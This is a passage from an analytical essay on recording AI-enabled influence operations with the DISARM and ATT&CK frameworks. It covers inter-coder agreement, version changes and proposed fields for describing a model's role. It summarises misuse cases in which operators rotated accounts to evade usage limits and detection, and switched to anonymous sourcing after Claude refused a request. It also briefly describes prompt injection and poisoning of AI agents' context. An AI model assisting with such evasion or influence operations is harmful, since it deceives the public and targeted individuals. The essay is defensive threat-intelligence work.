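Coding a single case mostly helps the people who want to act on it. Coding hundreds of cases has larger benefits. In its fourth yearly report on FIMI, the EEAS (2026) found AI-related techniques in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 (27%), up from 41 incidents in 2024.

The EEAS also used codes to compare what different governments try to achieve. DISARM's techniques under TA02 Plan Objectives include Dismiss, Distort, Distract, Dismay and Divide (T0075 to T0079). In the incidents that the EEAS attributed to Russia, the operators mostly tried to distort information or widen divisions in a society. In those it attributed to China, they mostly dismissed criticism as biased. Comparing objectives is more useful than comparing topics, because the comparison would still make sense if both governments moved on to new topics.

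The main weakness of the AI figures is the sample, which the EEAS itself calls selective and not representative of all FIMI activity. The EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language. It recorded about 43,000 pieces of content on 19 platforms, but 88% of the instances were on X. It attributes this partly to the number of fake accounts there and partly to easier access to data. The 27% therefore mostly describes operations visible on X. If operators rely more on AI for TikTok videos than for posts on X, the true share could be a lot higher.

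Analysts can also miss AI-written text, which again suggests that 27% is too low, even for the incidents in the sample. But the reported growth may be too high. By 2025 everybody in the field was looking for AI, so analysts may have recognised AI use that they would have missed a year earlier. Two data points are also too few to support the claim in the foreword by Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, that the use of AI "has increased exponentially". The safest conclusion is that AI use rose substantially in the kinds of operation the EEAS follows.

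The total also depends on which codes count as AI-related. Version 1.6.1 has at least eight candidates:

- AI-generated text (T0085.001), images (T0086.002), videos (T0087.001) and audio (T0088.001)
- machine-translated text (T0085.008)
- AI-generated profile pictures (T0145.002)
- the use of a language model (T0154.001) or of an AI service for images, video or sound (T0154.002)

The count of AI use depends most on whether machine translation is included. If it is, an operator who put one post through Google Translate would count as a case, just like an operator who had a model write for a thousand accounts. Anyone who repeats the count should publish the list of codes they included.

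The EEAS found that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was of poor quality and that few real users engaged with it.

Comparing individual cases by their codes is harder than counting. Debunk.org investigated the Sprinter network on X and a separate case in which somebody posed as a journalist from Meduza, an independent Russian- and English-language outlet, before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election. The fake journalist lured candidates into online interviews. The operators then translated the interviews with AI, dubbed them into Lithuanian and put them on a Belarusian YouTube channel. Debunk.org's analysts found two codes in both cases: T0023 Distort Facts and T0072.001 Geographic Segmentation. But a large share of influence operations distort facts, and nearly all target a particular country. The overlap would mean more if the two cases shared something rare, such as interviewing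 politicians under a false name.

Codes do stay useful for longer than more specific evidence. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (Cotroneo, Natella and Orbinato, 2025) adapts the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. Domains and account names are near the bottom because an operator can replace them quickly and cheaply. Techniques are at the top. If the people behind Malaysia Pulse registered a new domain, the old one would no longer help anybody find them, but they would probably still rewrite other people's news and remove the names of state outlets.

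### Would two analysts choose the same codes?

All these counts assume that different analysts code the same behaviour in the same way. Debunk.org warns in its guide that they may not, and the guide itself seems to contain an example. It links the Sprinter accounts' posts on X to T0114.001 Social Media, a sub-technique of T0114 Deliver Ads, which covers paid advertising. The guide doesn't mention any paid advertising, so T0115 Post Content would fit better. If the name "Social Media" can mislead experienced analysts, it can also mislead a newcomer at an AI developer.

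Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts read 100 observations and decide for each one whether T0143.002 Fabricated Persona applies. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to another 40. They disagree about the remaining 20, with each saying yes to 10 that the other rejects. Their observed agreement is 80 of the 100, or 0.80.

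However, each analyst said yes half the time. Two people who flipped coins would both say yes to about 25 observations and both say no to about 25, which gives a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want a kappa of at least about 0.7 before they rely on a set of codes, although any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

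The correction matters even more for DISARM than in this example because the list is so long. Suppose two analysts each assign 15 of the 391 techniques to the Malaysia case and have none in common. They still agree about the 361 techniques that neither chose, so their observed agreement is 92%, which would look excellent in a report. Kappa is about −0.04, slightly worse than guessing.

Few, if any, agreement scores for DISARM have been published. The best-known test of the framework, in Newman's *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards* (2022), did not measure agreement. Newman conducted it for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that helps governments deal with hybrid threats. The test case was Operation Ghostwriter, a campaign that combined hacking with false stories critical of NATO and targeted people in Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Newman conducted interviews,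 defined two typical users (a communications officer new to DISARM and a specialist threat analyst), and then worked through three tasks: recording a sighting, choosing a response and analysing the incident.

Newman assessed usability against ten criteria, including consistency, prevention of errors and quality of documentation, and assessed credibility separately. None of the usability criteria covers agreement between coders, and people can find a list easy to use but apply it differently. The test also predates versions 1.4 to 1.6, so its usability findings apply to an older version of the list.

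Some entries in the list are likely to make coders disagree. T0128.002 and T0129.001 are both called Conceal Network Identity, have the same definition and belong to the same tactic, so two analysts could choose different codes and both be right. The entry for T0097.108 Expert Persona gives an example of a fabricated expert but labels it T0097.107, the code for a researcher, so an analyst who copied the example would record the wrong persona. A maintainer could fix either problem in a few minutes.

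The overlap between older and newer codes is harder to fix. One analyst might code Malaysia Pulse as T0098.001 Create Inauthentic News Sites. Another might choose T0152.004 Website Asset, T0097.202 News Outlet Persona and T0143.002 Fabricated Persona. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but a simple kappa would count them as four disagreements. For a fair test, researchers would need to decide beforehand which combinations are equivalent, and probably give partial credit when one analyst picks a technique and the other picks its sub-technique.

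Some definitions already include a rule for ambiguous cases. T0049 covers flooding a space such as a hashtag with inauthentic content, and T0049.008 covers doing so to bury other people's information. Under that rule, an analyst who can't infer the motive uses T0049. More rules like this would probably improve agreement between analysts more than general training would. As a test, two analysts could independently code Anthropic's nine influence cases in a few days, compare their results and write a rule for every disagreement that came up more than once.

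### Letting a language model choose the codes

An AI developer would want its own models to do the coding. The file of all the definitions is only 178 kilobytes, so it fits in a single prompt alongside the case. A model could propose codes for each observation, quote the evidence and list the alternatives it rejected. The analyst would then review the proposals, which should be much faster than searching 391 entries by hand.

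It is less clear how accurate the results would be. Cotroneo and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 94% for language models, but on the different task of matching fake news articles to the campaigns that produced them, using 12,155 articles from 43 campaigns. A model can often infer the campaign from an article's topic and wording. A DISARM coder has to choose any number of techniques from a list of 391, and much of the evidence is about accounts, software and motives that don't appear in an article.

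Most existing DISARM coding has been manual. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) uses DISARM phases, tactics and techniques to describe how, in July 2022, Russian-affiliated media and Telegram channels spread a false story that Ukraine had resold French howitzers. The paper also presents DISINFOX, a tool for storing incidents in this form, and reports a trial on 118 real cases. Cotroneo and colleagues identify manual annotation as one obstacle to large-scale use.

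Those 118 cases, or the 81 election campaigns that the Columbia team tagged, could be used to test a model, with some precautions. The model may have seen the published codes in training and could then recall them without any analysis. Some of the codes will also be out of date. If the model disagrees with one human analyst, nobody can tell which of them is wrong until a second person has coded the same case, so the kappa between two people is the first thing to measure. A model that agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other would be good enough for a first draft.

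A model might also make the same mistake every time. If it always coded attacks on politicians as Defame, its results would be consistent but the totals would still be wrong. Reviewers tend to accept plausible codes, so it would help to have them code a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers.

### When the list changes

Even when analysts agree completely on which codes to use, a change to the list can undo that agreement. Both of the Debunk.org investigations used T0090 Create Inauthentic Accounts, which isn't in version 1.6.1. The Sprinter report also used T0128.005 Change Names of Accounts, which is now called Change Names of Information Assets and also covers channels and pages. An analyst working from the old name might have left out a renamed Telegram channel, which clearly belongs under that code today.

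C4ISRNET's *Disarming cyber threats with ATT&CK* (2023), an article on combining DISARM with ATT&CK, shows how quickly a coded text can become outdated. In the article, a hacker invents research, puts it on a fake website with endorsements from fake experts, and asks interested readers for their contact details, which the hacker then uses to write a convincing phishing email. The article codes the research as T0019.001, the website as T0013 and the experts as T0009.

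None of these three codes is in version 1.6.1. The first is easy to trace, because the entry for T0085.007 Create Fake Research includes a note that it used to be T0019.001. The other two have no such note. A reader can guess that the website is now T0098.001 and that each expert is T0097.108 with T0143.002, but another reader might guess differently.

T0090 is harder to convert because no single code replaces it. An analyst would now use T0146 Account Asset for the account, T0143.002 for the invented identity and perhaps T0150.001 Newly Created Asset for the account's age. To convert an old T0090 into these codes, the analyst has to know whether the operators made the accounts themselves and whom they pretended to be. The old code alone doesn't contain that information, but the plain description and the evidence from the first and fifth steps might, which is another reason to keep them.

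Changes like this can distort trends. A chart of T0090 would fall to zero when analysts adopted the new version, even if operators used as many fake accounts as before, and the average number of codes per case would jump because one code had become three. The EEAS's comparison of 2024 with 2025 could have a milder form of this problem. The codes for using an AI service, T0154.001 and T0154.002, were probably among the assets added in version 1.6, in November 2024. If the EEAS adopted that version between the two years, its analysts had more ways to record AI use in 2025 than in 2024. This could explain part of the rise from 41 to 147, but hardly all of it.

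Besides recording the version, the simplest protection is never to overwrite the original codes. An organisation that wants to compare several years can then add a second set of codes from the new list, and recode the cases where the old code has no clear successor. The DISARM Foundation could make this much easier by noting what replaces each code it retires, as it already does for some.

### The Online Operations Kill Chain

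Analysts can also use frameworks other than DISARM. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues mention several, including ALERT, a classification of tactics for political disruption, and SCOTCH, which the US government uses. The main alternative to DISARM for listing what operators do is the Online Operations Kill Chain, which Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins developed at Meta and published with the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

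"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps an attack must go through. A defender who blocks one step may stop the rest. Nimmo and Hutchins describe ten phases: acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets and enabling longevity. An operation can skip phases. In the Malaysia case, the thousand accounts would come under acquiring assets, Malaysia Pulse under disguising assets and the voter data under gathering information.

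The Kill Chain is short enough to remember, and it also works for scams, spying and harassment, which companies often investigate with the same team. An analyst who finds the same fake accounts in a romance scam and an election campaign can describe both in the same terms. DISARM has codes for scams too, but its maintainers refer analysts to ATT&CK for malware.

For AI developers, though, the Kill Chain has a serious gap, because none of its ten phases covers producing content. That suits a platform, but most of a developer's evidence is about writing and translating. DISARM has a whole tactic for this, TA06 Develop Content, with separate techniques for news articles, documents, images and several other formats. The Kill Chain also has no equivalent of DISARM's TA02, which covers what the operators were trying to achieve. A developer that used the Kill Chain for the Malaysia dossiers could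 record who the accounts pretended to be but would struggle to record that somebody wrote a smear.

The two lists also divide behaviour differently. The DISARM Foundation's *Mapping DISARM RED to Meta’s Online Operations Kill Chain* gives the example of the Kill Chain item "Posing as fictional journalist". An analyst who applies it claims both that the account presents itself as a journalist and that the journalist doesn't exist. DISARM has a separate code for each claim, T0097.102 Journalist Persona and T0143.002 Fabricated Persona. After feedback from users, the Foundation decided that each new technique should cover only one claim as far as possible.

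This helps when the evidence is incomplete. An analyst who sees an account on X that presents itself as a reporter, but can't tell whether the reporter is real, can record T0097.102 without deciding. With the Kill Chain item, the analyst has to claim both that the account presents itself as a reporter and that the reporter is fake, or claim neither.

The disadvantage appears when somebody collects the codes for a whole case into one list. A list containing Journalist Persona, News Outlet Persona, Authentic Persona and Fabricated Persona could describe an invented reporter who claims to work for a real outlet, as in the Meduza case, or a real reporter who writes for an invented outlet, perhaps without knowing that it is invented. The first reporter is an operator, while the second may be a victim. To distinguish them, the analyst has to attach each pair of codes to a particular account or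 site, as the rows of the Malaysia table do.

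## Recording what the AI did

A code such as T0154.001, from the Malaysia case, shows that operators used a language model, but other investigators also need to know what the model did for the operators. Platforms and outside researchers mostly depend on the AI developer to include this information in a shared report.

### DISARM's AI techniques

These are the main techniques for AI use in DISARM version 1.6.1, based on the DISARM Foundation's definitions:

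| Code | What it covers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| T0085.001 Develop AI-Generated Text | Text that a computer composed, with or without human input | Product |
| T0085.008 Machine Translated Text | Translations by AI or other software | Product |
| T0086.002 Develop AI-Generated Images (Deepfakes) | Falsified photos | Product |
| T0087.001 Develop AI-Generated Videos (Deepfakes) | Falsified videos | Product |
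| T0088.001 Develop AI-Generated Audio (Deepfakes) | Falsified recordings | Product |
| T0145.002 | AI-generated profile pictures | Product |
| T0049.003 Bots Amplify via Automated Forwarding and Reposting | Automatic reposting, by AI or by simpler bots | Action |
| T0154.001 AI LLM Platform | An online service that produces text | Tool |
| T0154.002 AI Media Platform | An online service that produces images, video or sound | Tool |

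Six of these nine codes describe a finished product. That suits a platform's investigator, who may recognise a synthetic photo without knowing who made it or how, but it leaves out much of what a developer knows. The definition of T0085.001 mentions content "created by a bot without human input", but the same code applies when an employee asks a chatbot for one comment and then spends an hour editing it.

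The codes for images, video and audio share one definition, which covers falsified photos, videos and soundbites. The logos that a Burke Institute operator made with ChatGPT aren't falsified photos, so an analyst has to either stretch the definition of T0086.002 to include them or leave them out.

The two codes for AI services record the tool. The DISARM Foundation combines them with product codes in its coding of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network. The operators opened accounts on CapCut, a video-editing service, and made videos of invented news anchors for campaigns against presidential candidates in Taiwan. The Foundation coded the service as T0154.002 and the videos as T0087.001. These codes show what kind of service produced the videos, but not whether a person wrote the anchors' scripts or watched the videos before their release.

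T0154.001 is also written for operators who have an account with an online service. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0154.001* lists ChatGPT and Google's Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, among its examples. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a local machine, like the Chinese operators in OpenAI's February report, has no such account.

### Anthropic's mapping of hackers to ATT&CK

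Anthropic has tried using standard codes to record how AI is used in hacking, where it has far more cases than the nine in its report on influence operations. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify techniques, so the sample probably leans towards longer and more elaborate misuse. For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

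This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 ATT&CK tactics. The average was nearly 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 techniques, so each technique was apparently counted once per account, however often the account used it. The most common use of AI was writing malware, by 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

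Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score adds up three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention, including cases where one component is absent or unclear. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails.

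One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose an analyst rates the threat at 0, because the user meant no harm, the model's contribution at 0.9 and the potential impact at 0.6. (I.e., invented ratings, with equal weights for simplicity.)

multiplied: 0 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0

added: 100 × (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 50

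Addition puts the case halfway up the scale, where somebody looks at it, whereas multiplication would remove it from the list. But with addition, a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to work.

The top score, 100, went to GTG-1002, the group behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across the sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

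GTG-1002 stood out for how it combined its techniques. The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out most of the attack and choose each step based on what it had found so far. ATT&CK had codes for the individual steps but none for an AI agent that combines them.

All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK code, but this doesn't show that ATT&CK covers every behaviour. The team extracted techniques in order to match them to ATT&CK, so a behaviour without a code was unlikely to be recorded. A developer that coded its influence cases with DISARM alone would also find that every observation fitted a code. Similarly, the risk score includes the model's contribution, so an operation that hands most of its work to a model will score high partly by definition. The finding that a code is missing is more solid, because anybody can check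 the list.

### What newer versions of ATT&CK record

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates version 19 of ATT&CK to 28 April, five weeks before Anthropic published its mapping to version 18. The new version has two techniques relevant to AI use, both defined in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. T1682 Query Public AI Services covers asking a chatbot about a target, for instance to find employees' contact details or damaging information about them. T1683 Generate Content covers making text, images, audio or video for purposes such as fraud, and MITRE's *Generate Content* includes "influence activities". An older technique, T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence, covers getting access to an AI tool.

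ATT&CK's T1683 applies whether a person, a contractor or a model made the content, while DISARM's T0085.001 applies only if a computer did. ATT&CK's approach works better when nobody can tell how a text was made, as is usual for a platform. But an analyst who knows a model wrote it has to add T1588.007, which is about as uninformative as T0154.001. MITRE lists the GTG-1002 campaign under T1588.007 because the attackers "obtained access to Claude Code to support cyber intrusion operations". This is true but omits the most important fact, that Claude Code carried out most of the campaign.

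Version 19 also made part of Anthropic's mapping out of date before Anthropic published it. Fifty-five percent of the accounts had used T1562 Impair Defenses, which MITRE withdrew and replaced with several new codes. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, MITRE published a file that matches the old codes to the new ones, so Anthropic could convert much of its data automatically, while DISARM's users have to do much of this conversion by hand.

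A developer could apply Anthropic's method to its banned influence accounts, with DISARM in place of ATT&CK. The number of techniques will probably be a poor guide to how serious an operation is, especially since analysts differ in how many trivial codes they add. The risk score is less suitable because its impact component would be mostly guesswork. It's possible to establish whether a hacker got the data, but nobody can say with much confidence whether a fake news site changed a vote. The total also hides its components, so two companies could each report 60 points, one for a skilled propagandist whom the model barely helped and the other for an amateur who couldn't have managed without it. It would be better to share the components and let each recipient weigh them.

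In the hacking data, the strongest sign of a high-risk account was using AI inside a network after the break-in. The 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The nearest equivalent in an influence operation is probably a model that talks to people or runs accounts, rather than one that drafts posts for someone else to publish. But autonomy is not a measure of harm. Anthropic points out in its September report that humans directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Among its influence cases, state media outlets with ordinary editorial staff reached the most real people.

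### Two cases that strain DISARM

A single operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006. It produced fake Bengali news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The output went through cloud folders and became audio and video, and a script queued the videos on YouTube a month or more ahead.

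An analyst can code much of this with DISARM. T0085.003 Develop Inauthentic News Articles and T0085.001 fit the stories, T0154.001 fits Claude, and T0146 Account Asset fits the 29 accounts. The images are harder to code because Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models but hasn't identified which ones. Using T0086.002 would present as fact what Anthropic only infers from 1,500 prompts. The code also gives an image company no reason to check its own users. Adding a note such as "image model suspected, prompts in batches of 15" would give the company something to search for.

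The second case, GTG-84006, targeted Iranians inside the country and abroad. Anthropic linked it to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators shared an AI agent platform called Viktor, which was based on Claude. Each workspace had its own long-term memory files, which listed banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One operator added the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. With these files, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session.

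The operators also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy the writing style, told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it for live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved. The operators then analysed almost 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

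DISARM has two codes that fit the impersonation, T0143.003 (Impersonated Persona) and T0097.103 (Activist Persona). The closest code for the profiles is T0072.004 (Psychographic Segmentation), although that technique divides an audience into groups and these were files on individuals. The same three codes would apply if an employee had read the posts and typed every message. Adding T0085.001 and T0154.001 would record that a model wrote some text, but not that it was holding the conversations.

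The codes would also omit the memory files, which matter a lot to other AI developers. If the operators kept copies, they could probably load them into another company's agent and keep using the same style rules and evasion tricks.

Human control varied within the operation. A committee approved content, and correctors passed drafts up to managers, but the agent also worked through some sessions without anyone directing it. Calling the whole operation either "autonomous" or "supervised" would be misleading.

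The Kenyan case, GTG-54004, was much simpler. The operator supplied the topics, the talking points and often finished drafts, and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets that sounded spontaneous. T0085.001 and T0154.001 apply to all three cases, so a researcher who counted only those codes would treat the cases as equivalent.

### Fields for the AI's part

To distinguish such cases, a shared record needs fields that DISARM doesn't have. Each set of fields should describe one activity, such as the Telegram conversations, because the values can differ between activities in the same operation. The table lists seven proposed fields, with values for one activity from each case. Any field can be marked "unknown".

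| Field | Allowed values | Bangladesh: fake news stories | MEK: conversations as the activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI role | Research, plan, write, edit, translate, make media, build software, converse, run accounts, administer | Write | Converse |
| Autonomy | Prompted, batch, standing, self-directed | Batch | Unknown |
| Model and access route | Model and version; chat app, API, coding tool, agent platform, reseller, stolen access or local copy | Claude, version unknown; API, 29 accounts | Claude, version unknown; shared agent platform |
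| Other models involved | None found, suspected or confirmed, with their role | Image model suspected | Unknown |
| Refusal or compliance | Complied, partly refused, refused; whether the operator then found a way round | Complied | Complied |
| Link to published content | Observed, claimed, inferred, none found | Inferred | Observed, if the agent's logs show the messages going out |
| Uplift and its basis | Speed, scale or depth; measured, operator's estimate or analyst's judgement | Scale; analyst's judgement | Depth; analyst's judgement |

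The values for AI role are verbs because the product alone doesn't show what the model contributed. "Administer" covers an operation's internal work. For example, a Russian operation used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. At Radio Lengo Songo, a pro-Russian station in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001), the operators had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. They also scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to dismiss. None of this text was for the public, so a platform would never have seen it.

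Autonomy is "prompted" when a person asks for each output, and "batch" when a person starts a program that asks for many. An agent with "standing" autonomy works from stored instructions without a person in each session, as Viktor sometimes did. A "self-directed" agent, like the one GTG-1002 used, also decides what to do next. Autonomy is "unknown" for the MEK conversations because Anthropic doesn't say whether a person checked each message before it went out.

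The field should describe only the model's autonomy. Anthropic calls the Bangladeshi operation semi-autonomous, but part of the automation was an ordinary script that uploaded videos on a schedule. Operators could have written such a script long before language models existed.

A developer can normally tell which model an account used, though Anthropic lists the models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) only for its cases as a whole. Operators may be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic found resellers, GTG-50021, who offered discounted access to Claude and secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model. Recording the access route mainly helps other companies look for the same pattern. It doesn't show how dangerous a user is, at least in hacking, where Guru and colleagues found that users of the chat app, the API and coding tools had practically the same risk profiles.

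When a developer writes only about its own models, it is easy to overlook others that an operation used. The MEK operators also published videos of AI-generated avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian. Claude can't have generated the images, so at least one other tool was probably involved, but Anthropic doesn't name it.

The refusal field needs to include what happened next. The operators at Radio Lengo Songo asked Claude to name real people as militants because they wanted the security forces to act against those people. Claude refused, and the operators switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. If the record contained only "refused", another developer would learn that the safeguard worked and miss the workaround. Developers also have an interest in publicising their refusals, so a record should be just as explicit about requests that the model carried out.

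The link between the model's output and published content is "observed" when an investigator found the output in public, as Anthropic did with a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. The link is "claimed" when the operators said they published something or their own dashboards show it. It is "inferred" when the content fits the operation but no exact match proves the link. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several channels but couldn't identify all the channels that published it.

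Anthropic's report shows how this distinction can get lost. One case, GTG-84002, is an operation that Anthropic links to officials in the United Arab Emirates. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in the case study, it writes only that the operator wanted two people to deliver the testimony, and that it can't confirm whether any reached its intended audience. A separate field for this would probably have exposed the contradiction.

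Uplift is the hardest field to fill in. Anthropic defines it as the difference AI made to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but nobody has seen the same operation without AI. Anthropic writes that Claude took the output of individual employees of Russian state media "well beyond what they could produce unaided", but doesn't estimate their unaided output.

The best available evidence of uplift would be a comparison of the same people's work before and after they started using a model. If the railway agency's two employees wrote 40 comments a day by hand and then 400 with a model, the uplift in scale would be tenfold, and an analyst could mark it as measured. That wouldn't show that the comments were more persuasive. Most entries will be marked "analyst's judgement", and readers should give them little weight.

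These fields need the same test as the codes, because two analysts may easily disagree about whether a scheduled job is "batch" or "standing". A developer could check by having two people separately fill in the fields for the same ten cases.

### When an AI model is the target

In all the cases so far, the operators used AI as a tool. An operation can also plant false material in a model's training data or in the sources it searches to answer questions. The railway agency could publish 500 articles about accidents that never happened, in the hope that chatbots repeat them when voters ask whether the line is safe. Hardly anyone would need to read the articles. If the agency wrote them all by hand, a record of its AI use would be empty.

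Attempts to get a model to repeat an operation's articles belong in a separate class from using a model to write them, because different companies hold the evidence and have to respond differently. A developer whose model wrote the articles has the operators' prompts and can ban their accounts. A developer whose model repeats the articles may never have had the operators as customers. Banning an account wouldn't help, but the developer can check which pages its model retrieved and stop the model from using them.

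DISARM has several techniques that come close:

- T0023.002 Edit Open-Source Content, for example changing an encyclopaedia article
- T0046 Use Search Engine Optimisation
- T0049.008 Generate Information Pollution
- T0081.002 Identify Data Voids, which means finding search terms that return few good results

The definitions describe content meant for human readers and search engines. An analyst can use these codes to record the method, but has to add that the intended reader was a model.

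It may be hard to tell whether operators intended to influence chatbots' answers. LKM Company had Claude put internal links in its fake news articles to improve the sites' search rankings. Chatbots often rely on search results, so better rankings could also have brought the articles into their answers, whether or not LKM intended it. A record should therefore give the intended target separately from any effect on a model. To document an effect, it should include the chatbot's name, the exact question, the answer and the date. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should ask it repeatedly and report how often the false claim came up.

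MITRE's ATLAS is a separate list of threats to AI systems. It includes a code called AI Agent Context Poisoning. Zenity, a security company that worked on the code with MITRE, defines it as manipulating the context an agent's model uses to influence its responses or actions. The MEK operators also filled an agent's memory with slanted material, but the agent was their own and did what they wanted, so this code wouldn't apply to them.

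ATT&CK has also added AI techniques in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) among them. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow malicious instructions, either by entering them directly or by hiding them in something the model reads. These codes don't fit a false article about a railway accident, because the article contains no instructions.

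### New techniques, attributes or a second list

The best way to record most of what a model does in an operation is probably to add attributes to existing techniques. For example, an analyst would keep T0085.001 and attach "batch", "API" and "inferred" to it. Older cases would stay comparable with new ones, and an organisation with no interest in AI could ignore the extra fields. Guru and colleagues similarly recommend that ATT&CK have cross-cutting categories for the agentic and autonomous behaviour that links techniques.

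The main risk is that people will leave the fields empty. A reader can't tell whether an empty field means that no other model was involved or that nobody checked, so an analyst who doesn't know should have to enter "unknown". Somebody would also have to maintain the allowed values. The DISARM Foundation is the obvious candidate, but DISARM's licence would let a group of developers start without waiting for it.

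New techniques would be easier to adopt, because analysts could include them in their existing tools and counts straight away. Using a model to converse with an operation's targets should probably have its own code, since it is a distinct action that platforms may also be able to detect. Autonomy is a bad candidate because it applies to nearly every action, including writing, translating and posting. Splitting DISARM's five codes for AI-made text, translations, images, video and audio into four degrees of autonomy would produce 20 codes, which still wouldn't cover refusals or access routes. The split would also interrupt existing trends, as the removal of T0090 did.

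A second taxonomy makes most sense for attacks on models, which ATLAS already covers. MITRE links ATLAS entries to their ATT&CK counterparts, and the DISARM Foundation could do the same for codes such as T0049.008. For operations that use AI as a tool, a second taxonomy would mean describing the same action twice and tracking two sets of versions.

The boundary isn't strict in any case, since MITRE's ATLAS includes *Generate Deepfakes*, a technique in which AI is the attacker's tool. Its code is AML.T0088, while T0088 in DISARM is Develop Audio-Based Content. If someone drops the prefix, readers could mistake a faked photo for audio content, so a report that uses both lists has to name the framework with every code.

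## Stating who is behind an operation

Attribution is a judgement about who ran or ordered an operation, given with a stated level of confidence. DISARM has no codes for it, and companies and journalists often use vague phrases. "Kremlin-backed" could mean that a ministry paid for an operation, or only that the posts suited the Russian government. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) warns that such undefined terms confuse readers about how far a government was involved.

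An attribution can stop at any of several levels. In the railway example, they would look like this:

| Level | In the railway example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The agency's accounts with the AI developer and its sixty Facebook profiles | Shared devices, payment details, matching text |
| Operator | The two employees | Names, working hours, language of the prompts |
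| Company for hire | The agency | Company email addresses, invoices, internal documents |
| Beneficiary | A ferry company that would lose passengers to the railway | Who gains if the campaign succeeds |
| State | A ministry, if it hired the agency | Contracts, payments, instructions |

The ferry company might never have heard of the campaign, so knowing who benefits gives investigators only a lead on who is behind it. The Bangladeshi operation promoted the Awami League throughout, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for it.

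Many investigations identify the company hired to run an operation but not who hired it. Anthropic, for example, traced an operation to LKM Company in France but couldn't identify the company's customers. Pamment and Smith looked at a database of 520 takedowns, in which platforms removed networks of accounts. Public relations and marketing firms made up about 21% of the attributions, and governments 7%.

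State involvement also comes in degrees. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) applies a ten-step scale that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. At the low end, a state tries to stop an operation on its territory or ignores it. In the middle, it encourages an operation run by others, shapes it through informal contacts, or coordinates it with covert support. At the high end, it orders a proxy to act or uses its own staff. One step, "state-rogue-conducted", covers officials who act without their government's approval.

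None of these steps settles whether a state is legally responsible. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) separates technical attribution, which relies on the available evidence, from attribution under the international law of state responsibility. An AI developer can contribute to technical attribution but has no authority over legal attribution.

### Why shared techniques don't identify an actor

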